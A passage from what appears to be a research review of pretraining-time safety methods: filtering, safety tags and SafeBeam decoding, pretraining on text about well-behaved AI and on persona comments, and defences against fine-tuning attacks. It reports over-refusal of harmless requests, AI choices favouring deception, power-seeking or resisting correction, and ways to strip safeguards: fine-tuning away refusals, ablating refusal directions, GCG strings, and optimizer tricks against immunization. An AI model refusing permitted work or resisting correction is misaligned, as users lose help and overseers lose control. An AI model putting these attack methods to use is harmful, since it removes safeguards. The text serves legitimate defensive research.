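No known study has repeated the 4chan experiment with equal token counts or in a much larger model, but Tice and colleagues saw something similar in their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining was more misaligned than the ordinary model before post-training and less misaligned afterward. They suggest that Li and colleagues' account may explain this. When they instead added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the increase in misalignment could last through post-training. They trained one model per condition, so part of this may be noise.

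Li and colleagues also didn't test whether their improvement would survive further training. Anyone with the weights could switch the steering off and would then have a more toxic model than the clean one. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) came closer to testing durability in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They copied a one-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining and trained each copy on a different kind of text for a fixed budget of 500 million final tokens. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on general preference data then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the first and 24.0 in the second, averaged over three runs.

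The protection appeared only when the safety text came last, and it nearly disappeared when that text was a tiny fraction of what the model had already been trained on. The critiques of misconduct may be essential. Training on text about misconduct late in pretraining did lasting harm to Tice and colleagues' models, but here the text about misconduct also gave the reasons against it.

### Recognizing a behaviour and lacking a capability

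All this seems to conflict with the case for filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text. Rathi and Radford (2026) make that case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute, and it scored near chance on two medical exams. Filtering also held up better than a standard unlearning method against attempts to train the knowledge back in.

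Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained without medical tokens had little exposure to medical text, yet it refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. But the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

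Their explanation is that the two tasks differ in difficulty. To refuse medical questions, the filtered model only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones, but toxic text is made of familiar words. A model that has never been trained on a racist forum can still learn the names of ethnic groups, the verbs for hurting people and how to write a sarcastic sentence from other text. Li and colleagues' clean model scored 41.4 for toxicity without training on any 4chan text. Filtering left the model able to produce toxic text and somewhat worse at recognizing toxicity. The filtered-out details of a medical treatment or a pathogen are much harder to assemble from ordinary text.

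*No Safe Dose* (2026) found a comparable limit in image generators. Removing unsafe pictures from the training data made unsafe output less common with almost no loss of quality, but the generators still produced some even when the filter had removed every picture it flagged. Later fine-tuning on only safe images made unsafe output more common again.

Filtering knowledge out of the training text also makes alignment harder, because a model can't distinguish between topics it hasn't learned. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as ordinary models, but probes on the filtered models' activations had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without virology text might learn to refuse the whole subject and still be unable to tell a question about vaccine storage from one about making a virus more contagious.

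A developer could therefore filter out the technical details that make an attack possible and keep the text that shows what attacks, threats and abuse look like. Tice and colleagues similarly suggest removing especially harmful text about AI and putting the rest in a better context. Text about manipulation would be harder to divide this way, because a detailed account of how a fraudster wins someone's trust teaches a model both to recognise the method and to use it.

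## Safety labels and alignment text in pretraining

Developers can also keep a harmful subject in the training text but rewrite the page to explain the harm, or add examples of refusals, a warning label, or comments from the character they want the assistant to become. These changes don't need a new loss term, because the model learns to predict the altered text. The aim is to teach a model to recognise harm without making it as toxic as the models Li and colleagues trained on unlabelled 4chan posts.

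### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

The fullest recipe comes from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, using two classifiers and keeping the higher score. They then changed the harmful text in four ways:

- A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, adding context about the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
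- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The speakers have varied names and occupations, so refusing isn't tied to the word "assistant".
- The language model turned these dialogues into articles about why the requests were wrong, which the researchers call moral education.
- In text that stayed harmful, they inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length. Safe text never contains this tag.

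They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them ordinary instruction tuning that included refusals. At that point nearly all attacks failed on every model, including one pretrained on raw web text. The differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems:

| Pretraining text (no tags) | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
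| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly less safe than training on everything. The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but by its own figures, moral education lowered attack success by 5.1 points, refusals by 8.5, and rewritten pages by 10.2. The researchers added these ingredients in a fixed order, so the figures don't show what each would do alone.

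Attack success after the maths fine-tuning was about 8% when the tags were also used in pretraining, and about 30% when the researchers added them only during instruction tuning, to a model with standard pretraining. They conclude that a model has to learn the association early for it to last. This comparison probably overstates the effect of timing, because the 8% matches their result for the complete recipe, which also includes the rewritten pages, refusals and articles. Those reduced attack success to 20% without any tags. A cleaner test would give both models the same altered text and vary only when the tags appear.

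A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues did not find this problem on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested the released model on two other sets of harmless requests and found that it refused 33.2% of them, about twice the rate of the paper's own models of the same size. Applying the paper's post-training to the pretrained version instead reduced refusals to 17.3%, but attacks then succeeded more often. Some of the released model's safety therefore seems to depend on its post-training.

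The same researchers audited one of the two classifiers on a different collection of web text. Of 975 documents given the highest harm score, a stronger language model gave the same score to only 2.7% and rated 61% essentially harmless, including source code and chemical safety sheets. If the classifier was as inaccurate on the original data, some of the text marked by the tag only looks alarming.

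### How SafeBeam uses the tag

Tagging teaches the model to estimate how likely a passage is to be harmful. Suppose the tag fills 5% of positions in harmful text and none in safe text. If a passage has probability q of being harmful given the context so far, the model should predict the tag as the next token with probability of about 0.05q. This is 0.05 for a passage that is certainly harmful and 0.025 for one that is equally likely to be harmful or safe.

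SafeBeam, the decoding method that Maini and colleagues built on this estimate, modifies beam search, which develops several possible answers in parallel. At each step it does the following:

1. It extends each partial answer with several likely next tokens.
2. It runs the model on each extended answer to find the probability that the tag would come next.
3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
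4. From the rest, it keeps the answers with the highest overall likelihood.

For example, suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and SafeBeam keeps two answers at a time:

| First word of the answer | Likelihood | Probability of the tag next |
|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| "Find" | 0.30 | 0.035 |
| "I" | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| "Breaking" | 0.05 | 0.010 |

Ordinary beam search would keep "First" and "Find". SafeBeam discards both and continues with "I" and "Breaking", which are more likely to lead to a refusal or a warning. This works even if the model never writes the tag.

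SafeBeam's rule is relative, so it always keeps half the candidates and discards the rest, even when all of them are safe or all are harmful. A fixed threshold on the tag's probability could miss harmful text in long answers. In training, a harmful passage has a tag about every 20 tokens, and only 0.6% of such passages would go 100 tokens without one (0.95¹⁰⁰). If a model has learned this pattern well, a long stretch without tags makes the text more likely to be safe under the model, so the tag's probability may fall during a long harmful answer. Comparing candidates of the same length largely avoids this problem.

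SafeBeam also needs an extra prediction for every candidate, which makes it slower than ordinary decoding. Like steering, it protects only models whose operators choose to use it.

### Starting the interventions earlier or later

For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, five of the same researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model trained on a mixture with the interventions from the start (0%). Two others began with only safe text and switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth, labelled 100%, trained only on safe text. The researchers ran the experiment with and without the tag.

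| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, training on safe text for a short period first often gave the most robust model. The advantage over starting immediately seems smallest after the maths fine-tuning, where the paper describes both 0% and 20% as good choices. SafeBeam usually worked best with tags from the start, except against the GCG attack, which here searched for a string of tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure".

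The researchers also trained a linear probe on the final-layer activations at the last token of 500 safe and 500 harmful passages, using GPT-4o-mini's harm scores as labels. The earlier the interventions started, the better the probe separated the two kinds of text. This effect was slight without tags and much clearer with them. It appeared in the pretrained models and persisted after instruction tuning. The first and thirteenth layers showed a similar pattern, with weaker separation. The researchers did not repeat the probes after the maths fine-tuning, the stage that revealed the largest differences in behaviour, so the results don't show whether the separation lasted through it.

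The model with the cleanest separation was not the most robust one under ordinary decoding. The way a model predicts the tag helps explain this. The tag's score, like any other token's, is the dot product of the final activation and the tag's own vector. Training raises this score on harmful text and lowers it on safe text, so tagging is close to adding a linear probe loss at the last layer, and we would expect good linear separation there.

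As with other probe losses, nothing requires the model to use the concept when it predicts ordinary words. A model can detect a bomb recipe and still assign 5% probability to the tag and 95% to continuing the recipe, and tagged harmful text trains it to do this. SafeBeam connects the readable concept to the output, but with ordinary decoding, refusal training has to make that connection.

The researchers suggest another reason why a later start works better, though only as a hypothesis. Safety text at the very beginning might interfere with learning basic language and produce shallow rules, whereas a model that already represents the world well could integrate the same text more deeply.

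The experiment also confounds timing with quantity, because the models that started on the altered mixture earlier trained on more of it. The first three trained on it for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens, and the fourth never did. The researchers reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety text, so quantity can't explain everything. This shows that more isn't always better, but a moderate amount might be best whenever it is introduced, as with the 4chan posts. The argument also doesn't apply to the probe results, which did improve steadily with earlier starts. More tagged text could explain that trend even if timing had no special role. Giving every model the same amount of altered text, spread more thinly in the early-start models, would separate the two explanations.

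Starting early did not reduce general ability much. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% for the model with the earliest start and 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. The safe-text model answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the earliest-start model.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues changed what pretraining text contains about AI systems. Documents about misbehaving AI made their pretrained model more misaligned, especially when the documents came late. On the questions these documents covered, the rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 67% when the documents appeared only in midtraining, and to 74% when they appeared only in a short stage afterwards. Documents about AI behaving well had an even larger effect in the other direction. The team used language models to write about 2,800 of these for each question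 it chose to cover. In these documents, which include news articles, research papers and film summaries, an AI faces a similar situation and acts well. Many explain why the AI rejects the alternative. They made up about 1% of the text for a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

After pretraining and midtraining, the model made misaligned choices on 9% of the covered questions and 6% of the held-out ones, compared with 45% and 40% for the ordinary model. Removing text about AI altogether helped less, giving 31% on the covered questions and 22% on the held-out ones.

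The team also added the documents at different times, then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The last column below shows the results when the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| When the model saw the documents | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout (5.5 billion tokens) | 9% | 13% | 9% |
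| Midtraining only (0.5 billion) | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| A short stage after midtraining (0.5 billion) | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Adding documents only in the short final stage worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, and used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. A developer could therefore get most of this benefit by continuing to train an existing model. Scores before post-training did not reliably predict scores afterward, since the best model rose from 1% to 15%. Each row reports a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

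Post-training was unlikely to close the gap in this experiment because its safety examples were mainly about people misusing a model, while the questions were mainly about deception and power-seeking by the model itself. Two more capable public models of similar size, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, chose the misaligned option 17% and 15% of the time without the special documents. So the added documents brought a modestly trained model to about the level these two had reached with more conventional training. The results don't show how much the documents would add to a stronger post-training recipe.

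The effect also persisted after benign fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python tasks, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same as after post-training. The ordinary model's rate was also stable, so the test doesn't show that alignment text makes good behaviour more durable.

In a harsher test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on conversations that contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Narrow training of this kind can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. All the models they tested became broadly misaligned, and the one pretrained on good examples had no consistent advantage.

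Adding stories about kind and virtuous AI characters during midtraining worked much less well than adding documents about specific high-stakes decisions. The stories used many of their tokens on plot and scenery, and their situations were less like the test questions. However, the decision documents lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points after post-training.

All of these results concern behaviour, mostly choices between two written options. The team did not probe the models' activations, but they released models whose training data differed only in its text about AI so that others could. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that earlier work had not tested the approach in frontier models, after training for reasoning, or in realistic tasks where a model acts as an agent.

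### A persona from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (SPP) puts the assistant's own comments into the pretraining text. It builds on Marks and colleagues' account that post-training selects an assistant from the many characters a model has learned to simulate. If that is right, a developer could write the desired character into the pretraining text and later teach the model that this character is the assistant.

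The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 short articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and harm. A language model then wrote a first-person comment for about 10% of the pretraining documents, split evenly by token count between harmful and benign ones. For instance, a comment partway through a payday loan advertisement might object that the advertisement hides the interest rate and cite the article on manipulation. A special token comes before each comment. Later tokens in the document can't attend to the comment, so the model learns to predict them as if the comment weren't there.

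The comments average 53 tokens and make up only 0.55% of the training text, but generating them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as pretraining the larger model. They can be reused to train other models.

The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion. At each size, one version trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another trained on the same comments only in a final midtraining stage, and a third trained on them in both. The first two versions trained on equal amounts of alignment text, which avoids the main confound in the earlier timing study. All versions then went through supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 single-turn conversations whose answers expressed the persona. A tenth of the conversations were about safety.

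Early comments helped most with judgement. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the larger model with comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model and 19 points less often than the version with late comments. In the smaller model, the differences were only about 2 and 4 points. The researchers conclude that the benefit grows with scale. The result is promising, but two model sizes, with one run of each version at each size, are too few to establish a trend.

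The exception was dilemmas about whether an AI should accept correction from people, where the ordinary model was the least misaligned. This might be because a persona with stronger values of its own is less willing to defer, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Jailbreak resistance followed a different pattern. Every version with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the ordinary model, and late comments worked at least as well as early ones. This fits the earlier timing study, where starting immediately was usually not best for robustness under ordinary decoding.

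The tests measure the models' values indirectly. When asked to answer with a letter, these small models chose the first option about 95% of the time. For the test on the constitution, the researchers therefore presented each question with its options in four different orders and added up the log probabilities of each option. This cancels the bias toward the first option, but it only shows which option a model assigns a higher probability, which may differ from what the model would write in a real conversation.

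### Keeping the persona after pretraining

The early comments had their full benefit only when the later fine-tuning used the same persona. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on the datasets' original answers to the same prompts, most of the advantage on the moral dilemmas disappeared. In the version with both early and late comments, average attack success was 39% after fine-tuning on the original answers and 12% after fine-tuning on answers in the same persona.

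They also tested directly whether what a model learned in pretraining carried over to the assistant. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a given article of the constitution, then asked questions to which that article applied. The model with early comments still cited the removed articles 21% as often as it did when fine-tuned on all the examples. The ordinary model, which had never encountered those articles, never cited them.

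After further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, all the models did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but those with early comments kept their lead. The models also became less likely to refuse direct harmful requests. Attack success rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early comments made no clear difference. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

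Maini and colleagues, by contrast, reported a low attack rate after maths fine-tuning. Their pretraining text contained explicit refusals, which the persona's comments generally did not, and their fine-tuning set was much smaller. Either difference could explain the contrast, and no experiment has varied them separately.

The SPP researchers examined representations only indirectly, by removing each finished model's refusal direction from its weights. Refusals fell sharply in every model, and most in the models trained with comments. The models with early comments still did better than the others on the constitution and the dilemmas, so those choices don't depend only on the refusal direction.

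The researchers suggest that training on the comments may have given the models a sharper representation of harm, which would be easier to find and remove. If so, both developers and attackers could intervene more precisely. But the researchers measured only how the models behaved after the ablation, not how well the models separated harmful from harmless text or how much the refusal direction overlapped with other directions. In the forum discussion of an early version of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, someone replying for the project said that measuring the effect on the models' internals was one of its main priorities.

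## Resistance to fine-tuning attacks

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it on harmful answers to remove its refusals, or on virology papers to restore a subject that the developer took out. Unlike removing a refusal direction, which the SPP researchers did to their own models, fine-tuning doesn't require the attacker to find that direction. Developers can't recall published weights, so a defense should be judged by how much data and compute these attacks take.

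### How a relearning test works

In a relearning test, researchers act as the attacker. They take a model that lacks some capability, fine-tune it on text about the relevant subject, and measure its loss or accuracy during training. Some count the steps until it matches a model that never had anything removed. Others fix the amount of fine-tuning and report how much of the capability came back.

Step counts from different tests can't be compared without knowing how much text each step contains. A step in the SGTM test described below contains about 260,000 tokens of biology, while a step in the largest filtering test contains about 33,000. So 350 steps in the SGTM test contain about as much relevant text as 2,800 steps in the filtering test.

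How long a defence appears to last depends on the attacker's learning rate, which scales how far each fine-tuning step moves the parameters. Halving the rate roughly halves the early progress per step, so the same defence appears to last about twice as many steps. Setting it too high can wreck the model, which can also be mistaken for resistance. A serious attacker would try several rates and keep the one that works best.

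Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, build this search into their definition of resistance. They measure the attacker's advantage from starting with the treated model as

max_f M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max_f M(f(θ_random, Dₙ))

Here Dₙ is a set of n training examples, f is a fine-tuning procedure with its settings, and M is performance on the harmful task after fine-tuning. The treated model has parameters θ, and an untrained network of the same design has parameters θ_random. If the difference is zero or less, starting from the treated model gives the attacker no advantage over starting from the untrained network.

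The comparison with an untrained network is useful because no defence can hold forever, since any capable network will learn a subject given enough data. A failed attack is only provisional evidence because of the maximum over f. A wider search can only match or improve on the best attack already found against the treated model.

### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues took the 254-million-parameter models from which they had removed biology and fine-tuned all the parameters on equal amounts of biology and other text. They stopped when the loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all the data. For comparison, they applied RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text, to the model trained on all the data.

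| Removal method | Steps to regain ordinary biology loss | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The attack on SGTM used about two-thirds as many biology tokens, which is closer to teaching the subject again than to uncovering hidden knowledge. The attack on RMU succeeded with about a tenth as many as the training set contained.

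SGTM's result could partly reflect a weaker model, since its general performance was below that of both filtered models. To check this, Shilov and colleagues attacked earlier checkpoints of the filtered models whose general losses were close to SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weak-filter model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, and then the two curves converged. They suggest that SGTM had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially, while much of the rest was as hard to relearn as if the model had never trained on it.

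The paper does not report a search over learning rates for the attack. A better rate might change the gap between 325 and 350 steps, but it is less likely to erase the sevenfold gap between SGTM and RMU.

### Half a million tokens against GRAM

Roland and colleagues fixed the attacker's budget instead. In their main tests, the attacker had 512 sequences (about 0.5 million tokens) from each removed subject and could train on them up to 200 times. Training used a quarter of the highest pretraining learning rate and stopped when the validation loss no longer improved.

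This attack processed up to 105 million tokens, so it could be as large as the one on SGTM by that measure, but it used less than a hundredth as much distinct text. Repeating a small sample can help a model recover what it already encodes, but it can't supply facts that the sample doesn't contain. The test is therefore good at exposing suppressed knowledge but provides little evidence about an attacker with a library of virology papers. The researchers describe the attacker they tested as limited and expect more data or compute to restore part of the capability even in filtered models.

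At 800 million parameters, filtering, GRAM and the adapters all held up about equally well, while the attack undid most of the removal by the post-hoc method MaxEnt. The paper gives exact figures for a smaller test, in which the attacker trained 26-million-parameter models for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each removed story topic:

| Method | Compute ratio on removed topics, before attack | After attack | Share of the gap to an ordinary model closed |
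|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts a topic as well as an ordinary model does. The last column shows each method's rise divided by its original distance from 1. GRAM and filtering performed almost equally, and MaxEnt lost almost all its effect. The adapters did best, but their general performance was the lowest of the four, at 0.84 against 0.94 or more for the others, so part of their apparent resistance may come from general weakness.

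GRAM's resistance also depends on how strictly it keeps text on a sensitive topic from updating the shared parameters. The attacked model reached a ratio of 0.78 when such text never updated them and 0.97, almost full recovery, when it always did. A developer who allows more of these updates in order to improve the general model therefore gets less resistance to relearning and a weaker initial removal.

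In the scaling experiment, as models grew from 50 million to five billion parameters, the attack recovered less and less relative to an ordinary model of the same size. This is partly because the attack used half a million tokens at every size, which is about 22% of what the smallest ordinary model trained on for each sensitive subject but only 0.2% of what the largest one did. The trend shows that a small, fixed sample becomes less useful against larger models, but it doesn't show that larger models would resist an attacker whose resources also grew.

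### Filtering tokens or whole documents

Rathi and Radford gave the attacker a proper search. They fine-tuned their models on medical papers and chose, for each model separately, the learning rate that restored ordinary performance in the fewest steps. They compared RMU with three ways of filtering the pretraining text:

- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier considers medical.
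- Loss masking leaves medical tokens in place but doesn't train the model to predict them.
- Token removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as RMU before the model matched an ordinary one. Loss masking required three times as many, and token removal 13 times. (The paper's summary gives the last figure as ten.)

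The gap between loss masking and removal suggests that a model learns something useful about medical words even when they appear only as context. With loss masking, the word "insulin" can still help the model predict the ordinary words that follow it, so the model learns a meaningful representation of "insulin" that an attacker can later build on.

Document filtering gives only a small advantage, so different kinds of filtering should not be treated as one defence. Before the attack, the largest document-filtered model predicted medical text as well as an ordinary model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. For token removal, the fraction was about a seven-thousandth. A document filter leaves medical sentences in documents about other subjects, and these sentences seem to give the attacker a much better starting point.

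A model's initial performance alone is a poor predictor of how well it resists fine-tuning attacks. At the start of the attack, the RMU model had a substantially higher medical loss than the filtered models, but its loss almost immediately fell steeply, while theirs fell gradually.

Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover as a share of their pretraining compute, and this share fell most steeply for RMU. This result and Roland and colleagues' finding that resistance grows with scale can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. If one model trains on ten times as much text as another and takes five times as much text to attack, the attack needs more text in absolute terms but half as much relative to pretraining.

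### Deep Ignorance

The largest of these tests is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. The strong filter removed all flagged documents. A weaker version used a trained classifier to readmit harmless ones, but only in the final 50 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

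The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on virology and related techniques that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options together and must assign the right answer the highest probability. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

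The attack consisted of fine-tuning each model for two passes over 24,453 scientific documents, about 305 million tokens in roughly 10,000 steps. It was run four times at a single learning rate, twice on all the parameters and twice with small adapters. The filtered models still resisted at the end. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that turns harmful representations away from their original directions, failed less than a tenth of the way through.

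This is much stronger evidence than a test of a few hundred steps, but the attack still took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used less than 0.1% as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, since the benchmark and its document collection cost more than $200,000 to produce. It is unknown how much data a real attacker would need, because the collection is deliberately less dangerous than what an attacker would want.

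The four studies set the attacker very different tasks:

| Study | Model size | Relevant text available to the attacker | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Up to 92 million tokens | No search reported |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million in the main test | 0.5 million tokens per subject, used up to 200 times | Fixed fraction of the pretraining rate |
| Rathi and Radford | Up to 1.8 billion | Enough to match an ordinary model | Best for each model |
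| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 150 million tokens, used twice | One fixed rate |

These differences mean that results cannot be ranked across studies, but all four found that post-training removal fails sooner than removal during pretraining. The gap was small for document filtering under the most careful learning-rate search.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions. The researchers suspect that the fake documents taught enough vocabulary to help the models guess, and that their scattered errors did not instill a coherent false belief.

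### When the attacker supplies the information

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning certain information, but the model can still use that information when it appears in the prompt. To measure this weakness, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book test, the filtered models saw only the question. In the open-book test, they also saw the abstract, which contains the answer, and they did well.

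Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt. They were also more resistant than models with filtering alone when an attacker put 16 worked examples in the prompt. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract, every defence failed, alone or in combination.

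An open-book test that gives the answer in a single paragraph is an easy case for the attacker. As O'Brien and colleagues note, someone who already has that paragraph may not need the model. A model is more dangerous when it can combine scattered findings, correct a failed procedure or explain a paper that its user can't follow. The questions did not test these abilities, which depend on general scientific skill that a narrow filter does not remove.

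The same weakness can be useful to a developer who keeps the weights private. The developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers only for vetted users.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The defences so far make relearning slow because the model never learned the subject, or learned it in parameters that the developer deleted. Another approach is to search for parameters from which an attacker's fine-tuning makes little progress. Henderson and colleagues call the result a self-destructing model, although nothing in it is destroyed. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), starts with a pretrained model and repeats these steps:

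1. It copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for K steps, as an attacker would.
2. It records the copy's loss on other harmful examples during this simulated attack.
3. It measures the original model's loss on a task that should keep working.
4. It updates the original parameters to lower the loss on the permitted task and raise the losses recorded during the attack.

In symbols, the last step is

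θ ← θ − η∇[L_permitted(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ L_harmful(θₖ)]

where θₖ are the copy's parameters after k attack steps and η is the learning rate. Because θₖ depends on θ, the gradient runs back through the simulated attack. Training also improves the attacker's own learning rate and output layer, so that the defence faces a competent opponent.

With K = 0, the method is essentially gradient reversal, because it penalizes only what a classifier can read before any fine-tuning. A penalized classifier can become reliably wrong, so MLAC also lets the simulated attacker recalibrate the classifier's predictions before measuring the loss.

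Henderson and colleagues tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They first had to replace all pronouns with "they", because with the original text even an untrained network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. No choice of parameters can offer much protection when a task is that easy to learn from scratch.

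The test attacker could try 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers, but fine-tuning the MLAC model still worked hardly better than fine-tuning an untrained network, at every amount of data tested. Gradient reversal had no visible effect. Simulating 16 attack steps during training was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

This is one of the few experiments that tested a defense against a real search by the attacker, but it was small. It covered one model, one blocked task and one permitted task, and MLAC had trained directly on the permitted task. The researchers didn't test whether users could still fine-tune the model for other legitimate purposes. They measured how much data an attack needs, not how much compute, and left adapters and stronger attacks to later work. An attacker could also reset some layers to random values, though this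 would erase part of what those layers learned in pretraining.

Later experience with larger models is discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, a related defence that trains against simulated tampering, out of their comparison because it is delicate and requires a lot of compute. In earlier tests, TAR had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Simulated attacks cover only the procedures that the developer thought to include, and each additional procedure increases the compute needed for training.

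### Slowing gradient descent

A more mathematical way to impede an attacker is to shape the curvature of the loss on the harmful task. Near a minimum, the loss looks like a bowl, and the condition number of its curvature matrix, H, is the ratio of the matrix's largest to its smallest eigenvalue, or the curvature in the steepest direction divided by that in the flattest:

κ = λ_max / λ_min

A round bowl has κ = 1, and a long, narrow valley has a large κ. This matters because gradient descent uses one learning rate for all directions. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. The steepest direction limits how large η can be, and a standard safe choice is 1/λ_max. The distance along the flattest direction then shrinks by only 1 − 1/κ per step. After t steps, the fraction left is

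(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ≈ e^(−t/κ)

which falls to ε after about κ ln(1/ε) steps. To cut the distance to a thousandth (ε = 0.001), gradient descent needs about 69 steps when κ = 10 and about 6,900 when κ = 1,000.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) builds on this idea with a defence meant to make κ large for the harmful task but keep it small for permitted ones, so that legitimate users can still fine-tune quickly. The connection to representations is clearest when an attacker trains only a linear output layer, with squared error, on fixed activations h. H is then proportional to the average of hhᵀ over the attacker's data, so a developer can change how fast that attacker learns by changing how the activations spread out.

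This step count assumes plain gradient descent, but an attacker can use a different optimizer. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, reduces the count to roughly √κ ln(1/ε). For κ = 1,000, that is about 220 steps instead of 6,900. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction and would reach the bottom of an exact quadratic bowl in one step, but computing H is impractical for a large model. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, scales each parameter's step separately. This can remove much of the imbalance if the steep and flat directions line up with individual parameters, but it helps less if those directions are mixtures of many parameters.

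An attacker who trains only an output layer can do something even simpler and whiten the activations first. This lowers κ to about 1 if the activations are centred on zero. Whitening amplifies the harmful information that is still present along the flat directions. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, there is nothing to amplify along that direction, and the attacker has to change earlier layers instead.

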